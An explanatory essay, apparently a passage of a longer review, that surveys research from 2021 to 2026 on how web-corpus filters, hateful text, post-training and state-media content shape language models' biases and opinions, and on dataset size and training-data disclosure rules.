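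Gururangan and colleagues call the individual effects relatively modest, and all the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. But GPT-3's sampling rule magnifies small differences in score. A page that scores 0.30 has a 0.84% chance of staying in the corpus, while a page that scores 0.37 has a 1.23% chance, which is almost 50% higher.

An article's subject affected its score much more than where it came from. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food. The regression on schools did not control for subject, so rural schools' lower scores may partly reflect what their students write about. The scores also had little to do with quality in the usual sense. Articles from unreliable news sites scored as high as articles from reliable ones, and Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan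 fiction.

*AboutMe* extends this to adult writers and ten filters. Lucy and colleagues simulated using each filter to remove roughly the lowest-scoring tenth of pages. A GPT-3-style classifier would remove 33% of home inspectors' pages. If it kept only the top-scoring tenth, it would keep 38% of news correspondents' pages. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations tended to score lower, but the relationship was weak.

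All the filters favoured individuals over organisations overall, and nearly all still did among pages on the same topic. The researchers had predicted the opposite, because organisations can pay editors. Organisations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive. The result complicates the claim that filters favour whoever has more power, though people who have a website with an "about" page are not typical of the public.

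Language filters have a clearer geographical bias. One was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from East Asia as one from Northern Europe. With topic and length controlled for, all four language filters, including the one used for C4, still gave their lowest scores to pages from Asia. Some of these pages mix English with another language, while others are in English but contain local names that cause the software to misidentify the language. Lucy and colleagues found no significant relationship between a country's scores and its GDP, so distance from the main English-speaking countries seems to lower scores more than poverty does.

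Newer filters have not solved the problem with dialect. Deas and colleagues tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on web documents, and 13 gave lower scores to African American English than to White Mainstream English. African American English made up 0.12% of documents in the RefinedWeb and Dolma corpora, 0.03% in FineWeb and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu. Most of the filters gave higher scores to transcripts of African American speech than to tweets or song lyrics. Because such transcripts are rare online, Deas and colleagues suggested that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters.

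### How much hateful text remains

Filters also let a lot of unpleasant material through. In *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) ran three hate speech detectors on 5.8 million pages from a late 2020 snapshot, before any quality filtering. The detectors flagged similar shares of the pages (4.0%, 5.2% and 6.4%), but often different pages. The highest figure came from a list of hateful terms and counted pages with at least three of them. Requiring only one term would have raised it to 17.8%, and requiring ten would have lowered it to 1.2%.

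Luccioni and Viviano then sorted the pages into thirds by how well a model trained on Wikipedia could predict their text, a common measure of quality. The sorting worked well against pornography. Pages with at least three sexual terms made up 3.1% of the worst third and 0.4% of the best. It worked much less well against hate speech, which can be written in prose that resembles an encyclopedia article. Two of the three hate speech detectors flagged a quarter to a third fewer pages in the best third than in the worst, and the other flagged slightly more.

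A larger, more recent audit by Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025), used GPT-4o to classify a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. GPT-4o rated 4.1% of the Common Crawl pages toxic, 3.9% of the FineWeb pages and 2.1% of the C4 pages. C4's crude cleaning therefore seems to have removed some harmful text, though with the drawback described above. Between 3.4% and 10.6% of pages, such as news reports about riots or advice on preventing suicide, discussed a harmful subject without promoting it. A word list is likely to remove such pages by mistake.

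Mendu and colleagues use "toxic" to cover sexual material, scams and self-harm as well as hatred, so their totals are not estimates of hate speech. On 491 pages that two experts had labelled, GPT-4o was weakest on hatred and violence, where it found 61% of the toxic pages and 27% of the pages it flagged were mistakes. Many of the errors involved news stories that reported hateful statements without endorsing them.

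Counting slurs and threats reveals little about ordinary prejudice, which people can express politely. Dodge and colleagues came closer to measuring it by counting positive and negative words in C4 paragraphs that mentioned particular ethnic groups. Near "Jewish", 73.2% of these words were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". The gap was smaller in New York Times articles and absent in Al Jazeera articles. This is decent evidence that the choice of sources affects how a corpus portrays people, though a paragraph about a war will contain negative words whatever its author thinks of the people involved.

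None of these audits measures whether extreme views are more common in web corpora than in the population, which is what the 2021 paper claimed. They provide only rough figures for the text and none for the population, and they don't count ageist writing separately. The 4% to 6% of pages flagged as hate speech isn't directly comparable to an opinion poll result, because a few prolific people can fill thousands of pages, and most people who hold a prejudice never publish it. A fairer test would apply the same labels to a corpus and to writing by a random sample of the public.

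## Effects on models, dataset size and documentation, 2021 to 2026

Dodge and colleagues also tested whether a question-answering model trained on C4 showed the same skew as the corpus. The model gave more favourable answers about Jewish people than about Arab people, matching the words that tend to appear near each group in C4. This is a correlation in one model, and showing that the text causes the bias would require changing the text, retraining the model and checking whether the bias changes.

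### Training on altered corpora

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 28 fairly small models on differently filtered versions of C4 and the Pile, another public corpus. Removing pages that Perspective API rated as toxic made the models less likely to write toxic text but also worse at recognising it. The strictest toxicity filter kept 61% of C4 and lowered scores on question-answering tests by 2.7% on average.

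Quality filters improved models' answers but also made their output more toxic. Leaving books out of the Pile lowered a combined score for toxic output by 6.2%, and leaving out pages linked from Reddit lowered it by 5.2%, while leaving out Wikipedia raised it by 4.2%. The books had unusually high scores for both profanity and quality, so a source's reputation doesn't reliably indicate what a model will learn from it.

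These results show that the choice of text changes how a model behaves, but swearing and insults are not the same as prejudice. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) examined prejudice more directly, in very small models. Deleting the 3.39% of training sentences that were toxic or hateful made the models significantly less biased and slightly less capable. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences hurt performance as much but did not reduce bias as much, so the hateful text itself was responsible for some of the bias.

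Deleting such text may still be the wrong remedy. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models on a fixed amount of C4 plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan share varied from 0% to 25% of the total. As it rose, the base models (pretrained models before any post-training) became more toxic, but their toxicity also became easier to remove.

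Their explanation is geometric. A model represents a concept as a direction among its internal activations, and it has more concepts than dimensions, so some of the directions must overlap. Li and colleagues measure the overlap, or entanglement, of concept i as

E(i) = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all other concepts j

Here each v is a direction of length 1, so E is 0 if the concept is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies on the same line as one of them. In a toy model, a pattern that was rare in the training data overlapped heavily with other patterns, and the overlap shrank as the pattern became more common. A model trained on plenty of abusive text may therefore represent abuse more distinctly, which would let developers suppress it with less damage to everything else. When Li and colleagues steered the models' activations away from toxicity, those trained with some 4chan text became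 less toxic than the one trained on C4 alone. They tested only small models, and they warn that 25% 4chan text is far too much.

### What post-training does to opinions

The GPT-3 that Bender and colleagues wrote about was a base model. Since then, developers have usually added post-training, in which people write or rate sample answers and the model learns to produce more of the kind they prefer. These workers, and the companies that instruct them, may have quite different views from the people who wrote the web pages used for training.

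Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys and compared the answers with those of 60 American demographic groups. For each question they calculated

alignment = 1 − W / (N − 1)

and then averaged the results. N is the number of possible answers, and W is the average number of steps along the scale that answers must move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose there are four options from "a great deal" to "not at all" and everyone in a group picks the first. A model that always picks the second scores 1 − 1/3, or 0.67, and one that always picks the last scores 0.

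OpenAI's base model davinci was about equally close to the opinions of very conservative and very liberal Americans, scoring 0.772 and 0.768 on a scale where higher means closer. The post-trained model text-davinci-003 was further from both groups, especially the conservatives, scoring 0.661 and 0.711. Across the models, post-training shifted opinions towards those of liberal, educated and wealthy people. It could also make a model's opinions less varied. For example, text-davinci-003 gave answers approving of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time.

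Much of the political lean in these early chatbots therefore seems to have come from post-training. But Santurkar and colleagues also found that all the models, including the base models, represented people over 65 poorly. This fits Bender and colleagues' concern about older people, though it doesn't show which stage of data collection caused the problem.

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models towards one side of an issue. The more training the models received, the more they took that side by default and the worse they became at adopting the other side on request. This happened with all three common post-training methods the researchers tried.

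*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three recent base models with their post-trained versions on 59 Pew questions about the economy. When the models answered as individual members of the public, the base models' answers came closer to the real spread of opinion in every comparison. The post-trained models repeated themselves and exaggerated differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans to about twice their real size, while the base models shrank them to about 70%.

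When asked to predict what percentage of people would choose each answer, though, the post-trained models usually did better. Grief-Albert and colleagues compared pairs of models with at most 32 billion parameters, because companies don't release the base versions of their best models. Still, their results suggest that a model can retain knowledge of many viewpoints from its pretraining data but express only a few of them.

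### Data or developers

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, challenge the idea that models inherit their biases from training data, and cite the Stochastic Parrots paper as a leading statement of it. They gave seven base models and their post-trained versions short accounts of clashes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was roughly neutral about China, but the post-trained version favoured it by odds of about 18 to 1.

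In six of the seven pairs, post-training moved the model towards China if its developer was Chinese and away from China if its developer was Western. A split at least that lopsided would happen by chance one time in eight. Only Qwen ended up clearly pro-China.

The title claims too much. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that the base models may have preferences that a forced choice doesn't bring out. There is a hint of this in their figures, since all seven base models were more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, though some of the differences were tiny. This is easier to explain by differences in what people write in the two languages than by post-training.

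In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that a slant in pretraining data can survive post-training. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a corpus derived from Common Crawl, for passages that overlapped with news written or selected by the Chinese state. They found 3.1 million matching documents, 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so most of this text had spread to other sites.

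The researchers then gave Meta's Llama 2 extra pretraining on state-scripted news, followed by ordinary post-training in English. After training on 6,400 of these articles, the model gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original model almost 80% of the time when prompted in Chinese. Other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates had a weaker effect. Llama 2's original training data contained little Chinese, and the new articles came at the end of pretraining, so they might have less effect if a developer mixed them into a large Chinese corpus from the start.

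This is close to what Bender and colleagues feared, because a powerful institution's view spreads across the web and into a model without anyone at the AI company choosing it. But their paper was mostly about people the web leaves out, while Waight and colleagues studied a government that floods the web with its own text.

Ordinary political opinions are harder to trace to training data. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) sampled the training data of three open models and classified each document's politics. There were 1.7 to 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in the pretraining data, and 4.5 to 6.3 in the post-training data. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the data correlated strongly with the models' answers, at 0.88 on average, and the correlation was already strong in two of the three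 base models.

That correlation is based on only eight points per model. The pretraining corpora are also very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, so a model's answers would match almost any of them, including ones it was not trained on. Ceron and colleagues say they have not shown causation.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) describes a better way to separate the effects of pretraining and finetuning. Researchers take two models pretrained on different text and finetune each one separately on the same two datasets. A bias that stays with the pretrained model, whichever dataset it gets, must come from pretraining. The experiment traced biases largely to pretraining, but these were errors of reasoning, such as overvaluing a guaranteed outcome, rather than social or political views.

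Pretraining data can bias a model, and post-training can hide, amplify or replace that bias. A chatbot's opinions and the web text it learned from are therefore weak evidence about each other, even when the text has been audited.

### The advice to limit dataset size

Developers did not follow the paper's recommendation to collect only as much data as they could document. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and developers have trained some recent models on about 20 trillion, more than 60 times as many. Today's models write working software and prove new theorems, which GPT-3 could not do. More data is only part of the reason, along with more computing power and better post-training, but a developer that had stayed at GPT-3's scale would have given up a good deal of this ability.

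Longpre and colleagues measured how leaving out data affects a model's performance by removing one source at a time from the Pile. Without Common Crawl, which supplied 27% of the data, scores on question-answering tests fell by 4.8%. They recommended including as many sources as possible and collecting more books and varied web text, which is nearly the opposite of a cap on dataset size.

But their results don't show that only size matters. Removing the books, 7% of the data, lowered performance by 2.7%, while removing the computer code and mathematics, 19% of the data, lowered it by only 0.1%. A model trained on C4 after a quality filter had discarded more than half of it still performed slightly better than one trained on all of it. Bender and colleagues were right that choosing text carefully can be worth more than adding to it, but they gave developers little reason to think that this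 required keeping datasets small.

The Stochastic Parrots paper's forecast that retraining would cost too much to keep up with social change has proved largely wrong. Even a non-profit, the Allen Institute for AI, released its first OLMo model in 2024 and had pretrained a third generation by late 2025. The models that Grief-Albert and colleagues tested in 2026 were trained on text collected up to 2024 or 2025.

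Longpre and colleagues estimated that in April 2023, a few model families pretrained before 2020 still made up about 58% of all downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Value-lock can occur when users never upgrade, as well as when developers can't afford to retrain.

Old pretraining data also has effects that are hard to undo. Longpre and colleagues pretrained models on versions of C4 that ended in 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, then trained each further on examples from particular years. Each year between the pretraining data and the test data lowered scores by about 0.4 points on average, even when the further training used examples from the test period. The loss is small, and the tests involved tasks such as classifying news articles, so they don't show whether a model's social attitudes lag in the same way. Newer text may not fully update those attitudes, because developers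 usually train on it together with older pages. Grief-Albert and colleagues note that nobody knows whether a model reflects the opinions of one period or a blend of several.

### Documenting a corpus afterwards

In the same year as the Stochastic Parrots paper, Bandy and Vincent (2021) published *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, which provided a datasheet for BookCorpus, a collection of self-published novels used in training BERT and OpenAI's early models. The dataset's creators had described it in a paragraph and six statistics.

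BookCorpus was supposed to contain 11,038 books, but only 7,185 were unique. 98 files were empty, and about 26% of the collection was romance. Hundreds of books carried notices that anyone who hadn't bought a copy should buy one. Researchers had trained models on the collection for about six years without publishing these basic facts.

The work also shows why it's better not to wait to document a dataset. BookCorpus's makers had stopped distributing it, and Bandy and Vincent obtained it only through a security flaw in the project's website. The individual book files contained over 170 million fewer words than the combined version, and Bandy and Vincent couldn't fully explain the gap. These problems arose with a corpus of just under a billion words, and a modern training set can be more than 10,000 times as large.

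A random sample can describe even a very large corpus in broad terms. Dolma 3, the pretraining data for Olmo 3, takes up about 4 terabytes, and anyone can download it. Ceron and colleagues drew a random sample of 473,837 documents from it and classified 2.17% of them as right-leaning. The standard error of such a percentage is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is about 0.02 percentage points. The size of the whole corpus hardly affects this error, so a sample of the same number of documents would give about as precise an estimate for a 40-terabyte corpus.

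The classifier's mistakes matter much more. On a test set of news articles, it recognised only 59% of the left-leaning ones. A random sample is also likely to miss very small communities, which Bender and colleagues most wanted documentation to reveal.

Search tools help people find rare material because they can look for a phrase in every document. Ceron and colleagues describe one that researchers used to find text about 32 US Supreme Court cases, and another that searches the corpus used to train the open model BLOOM. But users still have to know what to search for, a problem that also limits bias audits.

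The Common Pile, an 8-terabyte corpus released in 2025, comes closer to the practice the 2021 paper recommended. Its makers, led by the non-profit EleutherAI, included only public domain or openly licensed text, so they had to establish the source of each text as they collected it. Models trained on the corpus performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size. The project shows that a very large corpus can be carefully documented, but selecting text by its legal status does not ensure a fair mix of viewpoints.

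### What companies have to disclose

Most developers release far less. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* lists 23 well-known model families. People can download the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) for 21 of them, but the weights don't reveal the training data. Even among the three open models that Ceron and colleagues chose, only Olmo 3 came with its post-training data.

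Two laws now require developers to disclose some information about their training data. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required companies that release new general-purpose models to publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's template asks them to name large public datasets and list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by how much they took from each. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires a high-level summary of the data, including its sources, its rough size, when the developer collected it and whether it contains personal information.

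These summaries could show which big sites dominate a corpus. They are much less useful for finding out who is missing, because small sites fall outside the top 10% and neither law requires companies to release the data itself. Outsiders could not use the summaries to repeat the audits of C4.

For commercial models, researchers have had to rely on indirect tests. Waight and colleagues gave several models the first ten words of distinctive phrases from Chinese state media, and the models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. This is good evidence that the companies had trained on such text, but it can't show how much they used. Bladon and Bent had a similar problem with post-training, because companies disclose too little to determine which step changed a model's preferences. Outsiders were in much the same position with GPT-3 in 2021.

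### Where the two sides stand

Bender still objects to how companies assemble training data, but her emphasis has moved towards the people whose work they take. Her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the training data of large language models as mostly text scraped from the internet, along with libraries of pirated books. She counts this material as unpaid labour, alongside the poorly paid work of labelling data and rating answers. She also criticises researchers for treating a dataset's size as a sign that a system is general, which extends the 2021 argument that size does not guarantee diversity.

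She still defends the parrot metaphor. In her view, chatbots only manipulate the form of language, and people imagine a mind behind the text. Many researchers who share her concerns about data describe models differently. Li and colleagues, for instance, write about a model building a representation of the world, and they object to filtering partly because it leaves that representation incomplete. Yet their experiment confirms that abusive text makes a base model more abusive, so one can reject the metaphor and still accept that training data shapes what a model does.

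Documentation also has wide support among researchers who never adopted the cap on size. Longpre and colleagues complain of "documentation debt" in the same report that recommends collecting more web text. Ceron and colleagues want the composition of the data on record so that people can trace a model's behaviour to its source. They don't ask developers to balance left and right, since they doubt that real neutrality is possible.
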